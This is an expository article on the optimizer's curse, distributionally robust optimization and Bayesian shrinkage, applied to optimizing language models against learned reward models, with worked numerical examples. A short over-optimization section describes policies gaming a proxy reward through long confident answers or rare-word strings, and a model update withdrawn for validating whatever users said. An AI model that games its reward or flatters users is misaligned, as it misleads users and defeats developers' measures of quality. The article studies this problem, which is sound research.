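# Distributionally robust optimization as a correction for optimism when optimizing learned reward estimates

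## The optimizer's curse and distributionally robust optimization

The optimizer's curse is the bias that arises from choosing the option with the highest estimated value. On average, that option's true value is lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is individually unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where consultants and planners rank projects by expected value and recommend the top one.

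Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is one possible correction. It comes from operations research, the mathematical study of decisions such as how much stock to order or how to divide a portfolio. A decision-maker using DRO treats the estimated probabilities as only roughly right, considers a set of distributions that could plausibly be the true one, and picks the option whose lowest expected value across that set is highest.

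Developers often train language models by scoring candidate answers with a reward model, a learned estimate of what people prefer, and then pushing the language model toward answers with high scores. This amounts to choosing by the highest estimate on a very large scale, so the optimizer's curse ought to apply, and several research groups have proposed DRO as the remedy.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

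Suppose n options have true values v₁, …, vₙ and an analyst has an estimate eᵢ of each. An option's true value is the expected value the analyst would find with unlimited time, money and computing power. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, meaning that eᵢ averaged over the noise equals vᵢ. The analyst chooses option c, which has the highest estimate. Option b has the highest true value.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the result with two inequalities:

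e_c − v_c ≥ e_b − v_c ≥ e_b − v_b

The first inequality holds because no estimate is higher than e_c, and the second because no true value is higher than v_b. The term on the far right is the error in the estimate of option b. The noise does not affect which option is b, so this error averages zero. The term on the left, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, must therefore average zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever the noise can change which option is chosen. An option can rank first because it is good or because its error happened to be large and positive, and the analyst cannot tell which.

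In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of exactly 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. This average disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so a standard deviation of 10 would raise it to 8.5. It also grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. With a standard deviation of 1, it is 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten.

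The optimizer's curse depends on how the errors in the estimates are correlated. Smith and Winkler also consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst then picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. An error shared by all options doesn't affect which one is chosen, so a reward model's general tendency to score everything generously does no harm of this kind. The harm comes from errors that favour some answers over others.

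### Optimism and regret

Two quantities are easy to run together at this point. *Optimism* is the estimated value of the chosen option minus its true value, e_c − v_c. *Regret* is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one, v_b − v_c. Optimism concerns whether the promise was honest, and regret concerns whether the choice was good. (Usage varies: Ben-Haim's notes use "regret" for the first quantity, and Smith and Winkler call its average "expected disappointment".)

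In the example with three worthless options, the average optimism is 0.85 and the regret is always 0, since no other choice would have been better. Smith and Winkler then set the true values to −Δ, 0 and +Δ and keep the standard deviation of the noise at 1. The disappointment figures published for this case in 2006 were wrong because of a simulation error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new ones. The table shows some of the corrected figures, and its last column adds the average regret, calculated from the same normal distributions.

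| Separation Δ | Average optimism as printed in 2006 | Average optimism, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

When options are one standard deviation apart, the optimizer's curse nearly disappears in the old figures, but in the corrected figures the analyst still overestimates the chosen option by more than half a standard deviation. The analyst chooses the right option almost three times out of four.

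The table also shows that optimism and regret change differently as the options' true values move apart. Optimism is greatest when the options are equally good and then falls steadily. Regret starts at zero, because choosing between equally good options loses nothing. It rises while mistakes are both common and serious, then falls once the differences are too large for the noise to hide the best option. With unbiased estimates, average optimism equals average regret plus the average amount by which e_c exceeds e_b, which is never negative. Average regret can therefore be anything from zero up to average optimism.

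The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He describes a decision tree with many branches, in each of which a decision-maker compares two options and takes the one with the higher estimated payoff. Averaging the estimates for the chosen options overstates the value of the whole tree. The curse, Gelman writes, "is not that the optimizer is making bad decisions"; the naive estimate is too high because the decision-maker selected for options that look good. On this view, someone who only needs to choose an option, and not forecast its payoff, may have nothing to correct.

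That is right when all the estimates are about equally noisy, but not when some are much noisier than others. Suppose one option is worth 1 for certain, and ten others are worth 0 but have estimates with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The best-looking of the ten beats the safe option about 82% of the time, and each time the analyst loses 1 point of real value. Here the curse makes the decision itself worse, and a correction that gave noisy estimates less weight than precise ones would help. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy does this by pulling each estimate toward a prior expectation.

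### Scoring by the worst case

DRO assumes that the analyst has estimated a whole probability distribution, not just one number per option. Here Z is whatever is uncertain (demand, prices, users' reactions), u(x, Z) is the value of option x once Z is known, and P₀ is the estimated distribution of Z, often the observed data with equal weight on each observation. The nominal choice is the x with the highest expected value under P₀.

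The curse carries over to this setting. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that if P₀ is an unbiased estimate of the true distribution, then the value of any fixed option under P₀ is also unbiased, but the value of the best option under P₀ is too high on average. This is because the maximization happens after the data are collected and can adapt to their errors. The tutorial also explains that better statistics alone will not remove this bias, because when Z has m dimensions, the distance between the true distribution and an estimate made from N data points generally shrinks no faster than N to the power −1/m. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data. If the estimate cannot be improved much, the remaining option is to change the decision rule.

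DRO changes it by solving

maximize over x: the minimum, over all Q in B, of E_Q[u(x, Z)]

where E_Q means the expected value when Z follows the distribution Q. The set B is the *ambiguity set*, the collection of distributions that the decision-maker considers plausible. (Most of the literature minimizes losses, so its formulas have the minimum and maximum the other way round.)

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 asked how much stock a newsvendor should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Early ambiguity sets likewise included every distribution with a given mean and variance, even odd ones that ample data would have ruled out. Since about 2013 researchers have more often used a ball, which contains all distributions within a given distance of P₀. That distance, the *radius*, reflects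 how much the decision-maker distrusts the estimate. At radius zero the ball contains only P₀ and DRO returns the nominal choice, and the worst case gets worse as the radius grows.

Distributionally robust optimization is a theory of ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones. It is stricter than ordinary caution about risk, because the decision-maker assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set and judges each choice only by the worst of them.

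### Two ways to measure distance, with numbers

Which distributions are "within a given distance" depends on how one measures the distance between them, and the choice of measure has large consequences. For example, an option A that pays 4 or 8 with equal probability, according to the data, has a nominal value of 6.

The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. Moving the half of option A's probability that sits at 4 down to 2 gives a distance of ½ × 2 = 1 and lowers the mean from 6 to 5. Shifting both outcomes down by 1, to 3 and 7, gives the same distance and the same mean. No distribution within a distance of 1 has a lower mean, so the worst-case value of option A over a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 is 5.

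A *divergence* leaves the outcomes where they are and measures how much their probabilities have changed. If outcome i has probability pᵢ under P₀ and qᵢ under Q, the two most common versions are

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

chi-squared divergence = Σ pᵢ (qᵢ / pᵢ − 1)²

Now let Q put probability ¾ on the outcome 4 and ¼ on 8, which again gives a mean of 5. The KL divergence is ¾ ln 1.5 + ¼ ln 0.5, or about 0.131. The chi-squared divergence is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25. A KL ball of radius 0.131 or a chi-squared ball of radius 0.25 therefore gives the same worst case as the Wasserstein ball of radius 1, so radii are not comparable across kinds of ball.

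The two kinds of ball differ at large radii. At worst, a distribution in a KL or chi-squared ball puts all the probability on 4, the worst outcome in the data, so the worst-case value of option A never drops below 4. With a Wasserstein ball of radius 3, it drops to 3. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann state the general rule that every distribution in a KL ball gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under P₀. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists this as one shortcoming of divergence balls and a reason to use Wasserstein balls instead. The difference matters in practice when the danger is something that isn't in the data.

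The choice of ball can also change which option wins. Suppose a second option, B, pays 1 or 12 with equal probability, so its nominal value of 6.5 makes it the nominal choice. With a Wasserstein ball of radius 1 around each payoff distribution, both options lose exactly one point. B still wins, by 5.5 to 5, so DRO changes the forecast but not the decision. With the chi-squared ball of radius 0.25, the worst case shifts the same amount of probability toward each option's bad outcome. A again scores 5, but B scores ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 12 = 3.75, so the choice changes to A.

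### Learned rewards

A reward model scores the quality of a language model's answers. Training needs scores for an enormous number of answers, and having people judge them all directly would be too slow and expensive. Developers instead collect a limited set of comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and fit a model to predict those marks. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number.

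The standard way to link scores to comparisons is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers y and y′ have rewards r(y) and r(y′), then

probability that people prefer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)) / β))

where β sets how noisy the judgments are. With β = 1, a lead of one point means that people prefer the better answer 73% of the time, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. Only differences enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The "value" that a reward model promises therefore has meaning only relative to a baseline, such as the average score of the model before training.

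Next, developers optimize the language model, now called the *policy*, against these scores. The simplest method, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone: it generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Here the optimizer's curse applies almost word for word, with n sampled answers as the options. The heavier method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alters the policy itself so that high-scoring answers become more probable. In the classic form that Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on training language models, sets out, the quantity to maximize is

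average reward score − λ × KL(policy, reference policy)

The reference policy is the model before this stage of training. The second term penalizes the policy for differing from it, and the penalty is largest where the policy favours answers that the reference policy would almost never give. The exact solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(score / λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and their scores are 1 and 0, then with λ = 1 the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it gives that answer almost always.

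This KL penalty differs from a KL ambiguity set, though both use the same divergence. The penalty limits how far the policy may move from the reference policy, while an ambiguity set limits how far an imagined adversary may move the estimates or the data behind them.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) give an example of the second in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They put a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward function and prove that, for one prompt, it reduces to the set of all lists of average scores whose total distance from the learned scores is at most δ. Suppose three answers score 5, 4 and 1, and δ is 2. A policy that always gives the first answer has an estimated value of 5, but the adversary can take both points off that answer, which leaves 3. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first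 two answers has an estimated value of only 4.5, but the adversary can lower this policy's value by at most 1. Its worst-case value is therefore 3.5, so DRO picks the even split. Wang and colleagues criticize this kind of hedging and propose minimizing worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case value.

### Over-optimization

The learned score is a *proxy reward*. Developers want to increase the *gold reward*, the quality that people would find in the answer if one could measure it properly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between the two by using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large model, optimized against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. As optimization continued, the proxy reward kept rising, while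 the gold reward rose at first and then fell, and this later phase is called over-optimization.

Lambert points out in *Over Optimization* that over-optimization differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized policy earns more proxy reward on new prompts too, but a higher proxy reward no longer means that the policy is better at the actual goal. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, or strings of rare words that raise the score. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of its GPT-4o model after three days because the model validated almost anything users told it. Lambert notes in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's own metrics.

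How much of this is the optimizer's curse? A good part, on the evidence of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They model an answer's gold reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and suppose that the policy sees only M comparisons between answers. If K is the permitted KL divergence from the reference policy, and p the share of answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain in gold reward can be at most

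σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

By the formula, once the data are the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only 38% (taking p = 1). Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons, and a law of this form explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gold reward that the optimized policies achieved. Picking the best of many normal draws using noisy information, which is close to Smith and Winkler's toy problem, therefore seems to be a fair model of optimizing a learned reward.

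But the optimizer's curse in its simplest form cannot explain why the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues work through the case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed. Part of every gain in proxy reward is then illusory (half, if the two have equal variance), but the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does. Something else must cause the fall, such as noise with heavier tails or a reward model that makes systematic errors on unusual answers. A correction designed for independent, normal noise might miss the most damaging errors.

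The KL penalty is the traditional defence, and its record is mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold reward that a policy reached at a given distance from the reference policy. Lambert reports that in 2026 many developers drop the penalty when training on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Rewards checked this way are much less prone to over-optimization, but the problem remains when the score comes from a learned model.

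### What a correction would have to do

The first question about DRO is whether the value it reports can be trusted. If it scores the chosen option at 5, the true value should be at least 5, or at least 5 on average. A large enough radius always achieves this by making the score low enough, so the guarantee is informative only alongside a rule for setting the radius and some account of how far the score understates the true value.

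The second is whether DRO selects an option with a higher true value than the nominal choice. Options A and B show how the two answers can differ. With the chi-squared ball, DRO chooses A, with a promised value of 5. If good and bad outcomes are equally likely, as in the data, A is worth 6, so the promise holds, but B is worth half a point more. If the bad outcome in fact has a probability of 60%, A is worth 5.6 and B only 5.4, so the promise holds and DRO has also chosen the better option. Switching from B to A is an improvement whenever the probability of the bad outcome is above 4 in 7, but the worst-case calculation can't show whether it is.

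## Calculations: Bayesian shrinkage and fixed margins

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian remedy that they called "disciplined skepticism". Unlike a worst-case score, it accounts for how likely an estimate is to be wrong, and by how much. It is a useful standard for judging DRO because, if the analyst's assumptions are right, no other rule using the same estimates can choose better on average.

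### The posterior mean

Suppose the analyst believes, before seeing any estimates, that true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². This is the *prior*. Each estimate e equals the true value v plus normal noise with variance s². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v after the analyst has seen e is proportional to

exp(−(v − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(e − v)² / 2s²)

The first factor favours values near the prior mean, and the second favours values near the estimate. Their product is another normal curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where the two pulls balance: (v − m)/τ² = (e − v)/s². Solving for v gives

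posterior mean = m + w(e − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The weight w is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between options. If noise contributes as much variation as the real differences do, w is ½ and the estimate moves halfway to the prior mean, an adjustment called shrinkage.

An analyst who chooses by posterior means should expect no disappointment. The estimates alone determine which option wins, and given those estimates, the average true value of the winning option is its posterior mean. The average disappointment is therefore zero for every possible set of estimates, and so zero overall. The same argument applies to the option in second place. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, includes Smith and Winkler's diagnosis. The raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, but the decision-maker knows only the estimates,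 and so needs averages that hold given the estimates.

Shrinkage also makes the choice itself no worse on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about Smith and Winkler's paper, gives a short proof. Given the estimates, the average difference in true value between the option with the highest posterior mean and the nominal choice equals the difference between their posterior means, which can't be negative. If the two rules ever pick options with different posterior means, shrinkage gives a higher true value on average.

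### Equal and unequal noise

When all the estimates are equally noisy and all the options share a prior, w is the same for every option. The posterior mean therefore rises with the estimate, and the ranking does not change.

If three options have true values drawn from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), and are estimated with noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 1.20, but the option behind it is worth only 0.60 on average. Shrinkage halves every estimate, which corrects this average to 0.60 without changing which option ranks first. The best of the three options is worth 0.85 on average, so the average regret is 0.25 both before and after shrinkage. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several corrections on simulated experiments with equally noisy treatments. They recommend the uncorrected estimates to a manager who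 cares only about regret.

Unequal noise changes this. The table shows two pairs of options, all with the prior N(0,1).

| Option | Estimate | Noise standard deviation | Weight w | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
| F | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.50 |
| G | −0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.64 |

Between C and D, the nominal choice is C, but shrinkage selects D, whose slightly lower estimate is much more reliable. Between F and G, the nominal choice is G, but shrinkage selects F, the noisier option. F's low estimate is weak evidence, so the analyst still expects F's true value to be closer to average than the estimate is.

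Suppose a pessimistic rule scores each option by its estimate minus k times the standard deviation of the noise. Many DRO scores have roughly this form. If k is above 1, the rule picks D over C, as shrinkage does. Between F and G, shrinkage picks F, but the pessimistic rule picks G for every positive k because G has both the higher estimate and the smaller penalty. If the prior is right, picking G instead of F lowers the true reward by 0.14 on average.

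This disagreement is unlikely to come up often when there are many options, because it requires every option to look worse than average. If estimates fall above and below the prior mean equally often, the chance of that is 1 in 4 for two options and less than 1 in 1,000 for ten. When the leading options look better than average, shrinkage and pessimism both penalize them for noise. The second pair matters most when there are only a few options and they all look bad.

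With unequal noise, the choice also depends on the prior mean. If the prior mean were above 0.67 instead of 0, shrinkage would pull C up more than D, and the choice would be C. With equal noise, a mistake about the prior mean would have made the forecast less accurate without changing the choice.

Rankings can change even among options that look equally reliable if the analyst doesn't know how noisy each estimate is. A contributor to the online discussion *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this problem, "Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability". For example, suppose the prior is N(0,1) and each estimate has noise with standard deviation 0.5 or 3, with equal probability. An estimate of 2 then has a posterior mean of 0.78, but an estimate of 4 has a posterior mean of only 0.43, because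 a reliable estimate would almost never reach 4, and so such a high number is a sign of unreliability. The same may be true when a reward model gives a strange answer an extraordinary score.

### Fixed margins

A simpler correction subtracts the same amount from every estimate. DRO sometimes does this, as when the Wasserstein ball of radius 1 took one point off both option A and option B. A fixed margin never changes the ranking, so it can only help by making the forecast more accurate. The right size for the margin depends on how many options there were.

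The table shows average optimism when the noise has standard deviation 1. In the second and third columns every option is worth 0, as in Smith and Winkler's three-option example. In the last two columns the true values come from N(0,1). The margin of 1.54 corrects the average optimism for ten options that are all worth 0.

| Number of options | Optimism, all worth 0 | The same, less a margin of 1.54 | Optimism, true values from N(0,1) | The same, less a margin of 1.54 |
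|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.69 | 0.60 | −0.94 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.00 | 1.09 | −0.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 1.77 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.70 | 2.29 | 0.75 |

A margin that is right for ten options is far too cautious for three, and for a thousand worthless options it removes less than half of the optimism. Someone who knows the number of options, n, could set the margin to √(2 ln n), which the expected maximum of n independent standard normal errors never exceeds. This is safe but larger than necessary (3.72 for a thousand options, when 3.24 would be enough). But the last two columns show that the right margin also depends on how much the options really differ, which the analyst has to know or guess.

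Shrinkage adjusts automatically to the number of options. When the true values come from N(0,1), halving the estimates removes the optimism in every row. The winner among a thousand options has a higher estimate than the winner among three, so halving subtracts more from it. When every option is worth 0, though, halving leaves half the optimism, or 1.62 points for a thousand options. The prior N(0,1) is wrong in that case because the options don't differ, and the correct weight on the estimates is zero.

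### Dawid's selection paradox

The formula for w does not include the number of options, so an option with an estimate of 3 gets the same posterior mean whether it was the highest of 1,000 or the only one the analyst looked at. Many statisticians find this hard to accept. Classical, or *frequentist*, statistics judges a method by its performance over repeated samples with the true values held fixed, and it requires a correction whenever someone decides what to report after looking at the data.

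Philip Dawid described the conflict between Bayesian and frequentist views of selection in 1994. A posterior distribution already accounts for all the data, including the data behind the selection, so a Bayesian has nothing left to adjust. Yet with a very vague prior, the posterior mean nearly equals the raw estimate, which is too high for a winner by frequentist standards. Dawid suspected that the conflict came from the mathematically convenient priors people use in such problems.

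Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid's*, tested the Bayesian claim by simulation. In each run, ten drugs had true effects drawn from N(0,1) and measurements with noise variance 4, so w was 0.2. Senn recorded a randomly chosen drug in 500 runs and the drug with the highest measurement, the winner, in another 500. The slope of true effect against measured effect was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. On average, a winner and a randomly chosen drug with the same measurement had about the same true effect.

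Senn (2013) explains why in a later blog post, *Dawid's Selection Paradox*. An analyst who states a normal prior with a known mean and variance claims as much knowledge as one would get from thousands of treatments, each measured in an enormous sample. The other nine drugs in the experiment add almost nothing to that knowledge.

People rarely know that much, so Senn's 2008 paper adds a level to the prior. The drugs belong to a chemical class whose average effect is uncertain. A share γ² of the prior variance comes from differences between drugs within the class, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the class average. The other drugs now matter because their measurements give evidence about the class average. In Senn's numerical example, the noise variance is ½, the best drug measures 3 and the others average 1. The simple prior gives the best drug a posterior mean of 2. With 100 drugs,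 Senn's formula gives 1.01 if γ² is 0, 2.00 if it is 0.5 and 2.19 if it is 0.75. These three versions of the prior make identical predictions about any single drug, so measurements of one drug can't help an analyst choose between them.

Even here, the formula uses the other measurements and not the fact of selection. Selection does need its own correction in Senn's example of someone who measures one treatment 200 times, splits the results into ten batches of 20 and reports only the best batch. The lecture notes by García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, make the same distinction using a 2012 paper by Yekutieli. The ordinary posterior is correct when each candidate has its own true value and the analyst picks among candidates, but not when one true value stays fixed while someone redraws the noise until the result looks good enough. Choosing the best of many different answers is an example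 of the first case, and evaluating one model repeatedly and publishing its best score is an example of the second.

### When the prior is wrong

The guarantee of zero disappointment holds only on average over the prior, and it fails if the true values come from another distribution. With equal noise, if the analyst uses the weight W when the correct weight is w, the posterior mean of the chosen option is wrong by (W − w)(e − m), where e is the option's estimate.

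For example, if the real prior is N(0,1) and the noise has standard deviation 1, then w is 0.5. An analyst who thinks the true values have a standard deviation of 2 uses W = 0.8. The predicted value of the winning option is then too high by 0.36 on average with three options, and by 1.06 with a hundred. An analyst who thinks the standard deviation is 0.5 uses W = 0.2, and the prediction is too low by the same amounts. The same mistake about the prior produces an error about three times as large with a hundred options as with three, because the winning estimate lies further from the prior mean. Dawid made this point in a comment on Senn's post, saying that conclusions can become enormously more sensitive to the prior when someone picks what to estimate by optimizing.

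According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, people are more likely to make a prior too wide than too narrow, because they widen it to express ignorance. In ordinary estimation, this is a reasonable way to let the data determine the estimate. García Rasines explains why it goes wrong after selection. A very wide prior is a strong assumption that true values are probably extreme. If they were, high estimates, including the winner's, would mostly be accurate and need little correction.

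### Estimating the prior from the data

If there are many options, their estimates show roughly what the prior should be. Methods that use this information are called *empirical Bayes*. Smith and Winkler suggest a mild version that shrinks estimates toward a weighted average of the analyst's prior mean and the mean of all the estimates.

A puzzle in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* is a good test. Ten boxes of gold coins are each marked with a number. The first is marked 50, which is its exact count. Each of the other nine is marked with its true count plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die: 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The problem is whether to take the box marked 60.

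The difference between two such rolls has a variance of 66.5, and the nine numbers have a sample variance of 71.5. Only about 5 is left for real differences between the boxes, so w is about 0.07. The nine numbers average 48.6, so the estimate for the box marked 60 shrinks to 49.4, and the box with exactly 50 coins is the better choice. Its actual advantage is larger than calculated, because the commenter had put 45 coins in each of the nine boxes. Another commenter objected that adjusting the estimates just produces new estimates, which may also be wrong. The adjusted estimate here is indeed still too high, because the noise in the nine numbers happened to be positive on average. But 49.4 is much closer to the true number than 60 is, and it leads to the right choice.

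This calculation assumed a normal prior. Tweedie's formula, which Herbert Robbins reported in 1956 and Bradley Efron examined in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), needs no such assumption. Let f(e) be the density of all the estimates together, a curve that the analyst can fit to the data. If the noise is normal with variance s², then

posterior mean = e + s² × (slope of ln f at e)

To derive the formula, we write f(e) as the average, over the prior, of the normal density of e around v. Differentiating that density with respect to e multiplies it by (v − e)/s². The slope of f at e is then f(e) times the posterior average of (v − e)/s², and rearranging gives the formula. Where f is decreasing, as in the upper tail, the formula lowers the estimate. With a normal prior, it gives the same shrinkage as before.

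The shape of the prior can greatly affect the size of the correction. In one of Efron's examples, which García Rasines reproduces, the noise has variance 1 and the true values come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which makes very good options more common than a normal distribution would. For a high estimate, Tweedie's formula then subtracts almost exactly one point, so an estimate of 6 becomes 5.0. A normal prior with the same mean and variance would reduce it to 3.5. In this case a fixed margin works for any large number of options, because the best options really are better when there are more options to choose from.

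Tweedie's formula requires many estimates of the same kind. Geneticists have them, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a version that uses the estimated effects of genetic variants across the whole genome. The formula is weakest for the winner, which is by definition at the edge of the data, where there are few neighbouring estimates for judging the slope.

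### Correcting the winner without a prior

In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023) take a frequentist approach and look for corrections that work whatever the true values are. Their *conditional* method uses the fact that the winner's estimate must exceed the runner-up's. Given that it won, its estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's estimate. The method finds the true value for which the observed estimate would be the median of this distribution. This corrected estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low.

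Suppose the winner's estimate is 2.0 and the noise has standard deviation 1. The corrected value is 1.97 if the runner-up scored 0, 0.93 if the runner-up scored 1.5, and −4.8 if the runner-up scored 1.9. Shrinkage with the prior N(0,1) would give 1.0 in all three cases. The value of −4.8 is absurd as a forecast. It arises because the method requires a guarantee for each possible winner separately, and a near-tie provides very little information about how good the winner is. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a *hybrid* method, which first computes a wide interval that allows for errors in all the estimates at once, then applies the conditional calculation within it. Its guarantee holds on average across possible winners.

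Andrews and colleagues' main example is JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites in the 1980s. At one site, in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The US government paid for copies of the programme at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect over the same period was a loss of $1,135. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's curse alone cannot explain why the copies failed. In simulations based on the JOBSTART data, the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90% of the time, with a median error of almost $2,000. But San Jose's actual lead was so large that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3.

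Shrinkage would have made a much larger correction. In the calibration behind those simulations, real differences between sites make up only a little over a quarter of the variance in the estimates, so with a normal prior and equal noise, San Jose would keep only about a quarter of its lead over the average site. But the San Jose programme had done well in a separate trial, which favours the smaller correction. Using a normal prior means attributing an exceptional result mostly to luck, which is sometimes wrong, and 13 sites are too few to show whether the prior is reasonable here.

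The normal prior can fail even with more data. Andrews and colleagues also study how to choose neighbourhoods with good prospects for children in 50 American urban areas. The uncorrected estimates predict that children in the chosen neighbourhoods will rank 12.25 percentile points higher in adult income than those in the average neighbourhood where families with housing vouchers live. The hybrid method lowers this to 10.27 points and the conditional method to 8.19. The conditional intervals are 21.46 points wide on average, compared with 3.58 for the hybrid intervals. In simulations based on these data, intervals from empirical Bayes with a normal prior contained the true value only 1% of the time in some areas but over 80% in others. They contained it less often, on average, where the true effects were further from normal.

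These frequentist methods all leave the choice unchanged and correct only the forecast. Sample splitting also corrects the forecast, but it makes the choice worse. The analyst chooses with one half of the data and estimates the winner's value with the other half, so the selection doesn't bias the estimate upward. In the JOBSTART simulations, choosing with half the data lowered the average true effect at the chosen site by $514, or more than a quarter.

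## Theorems about the promised value

Shrinkage needs a prior, and a wrong prior can make its forecast inaccurate. DRO gives a lower bound on the chosen option's true value that holds with a stated probability. This is weaker than an accurate forecast, but it doesn't require a prior.

### The coverage argument

Let P be the true distribution of Z, and let B be an ambiguity set that the analyst builds from data. The data are random, so B is random too. Suppose that B contains P with probability at least 1 − a. DRO picks the option x̂ with the best worst-case value and reports that value, V. Whenever P is in B,

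E_P[u(x̂, Z)] ≥ min over Q in B of E_Q[u(x̂, Z)] = V

The inequality holds because the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any member, and P is a member. The true value of x̂ is therefore at least V with probability at least 1 − a. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) give this two-line proof for Wasserstein balls in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*.

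The argument still holds when the analyst uses the data to choose an option, because the event "P is in B" does not depend on which option is chosen. If the event occurs, every option is worth at least its own worst-case value. Kuhn and colleagues state the guarantee in this stronger form, for all options at once. An analyst could therefore keep the nominal choice instead of DRO's recommendation and still report that choice's worst-case value as a valid bound.

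### One option or all of them

An ordinary confidence bound lacks this property. If an estimate has normal noise with standard deviation 1, subtracting 1.64 gives a number below the true value 95% of the time, provided the analyst fixed the option in advance. Suppose instead that the analyst picks the highest of three independent estimates, and that all three options are worth 0. The bound then fails whenever at least one estimate exceeds 1.64, which has probability 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With 100 options, it fails 99% of the time.

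We can fix this with the coverage argument. Let the ambiguity set contain every list of possible true values in which no value is more than k below its estimate, with k chosen so that the set contains the real list 95% of the time. The table gives k for independent estimates. Its last two columns show how far the resulting bound lies below the winner's true value on average.

| Number of options | Chance that the winner breaks a margin of 1.64, all worth 0 | Margin k that covers all options | Average understatement, all worth 0 | Average understatement, true values from N(0,1) |
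|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 14% | 2.12 | 1.27 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.57 | 1.03 | 1.48 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.28 | 0.78 | 1.51 |

The margin grows surprisingly slowly with the number of options, only doubling between one option and a hundred. But the bound overcorrects in every row, because a number that exceeds the true value at most 5% of the time must nearly always be too low. Kuhn and colleagues count this as a virtue, writing that robust decisions "under-promise and over-deliver". It is a virtue only if the analyst wants a safe promise rather than the most accurate forecast. Like any fixed margin, k does not change which option is chosen.

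### Setting a Wasserstein radius

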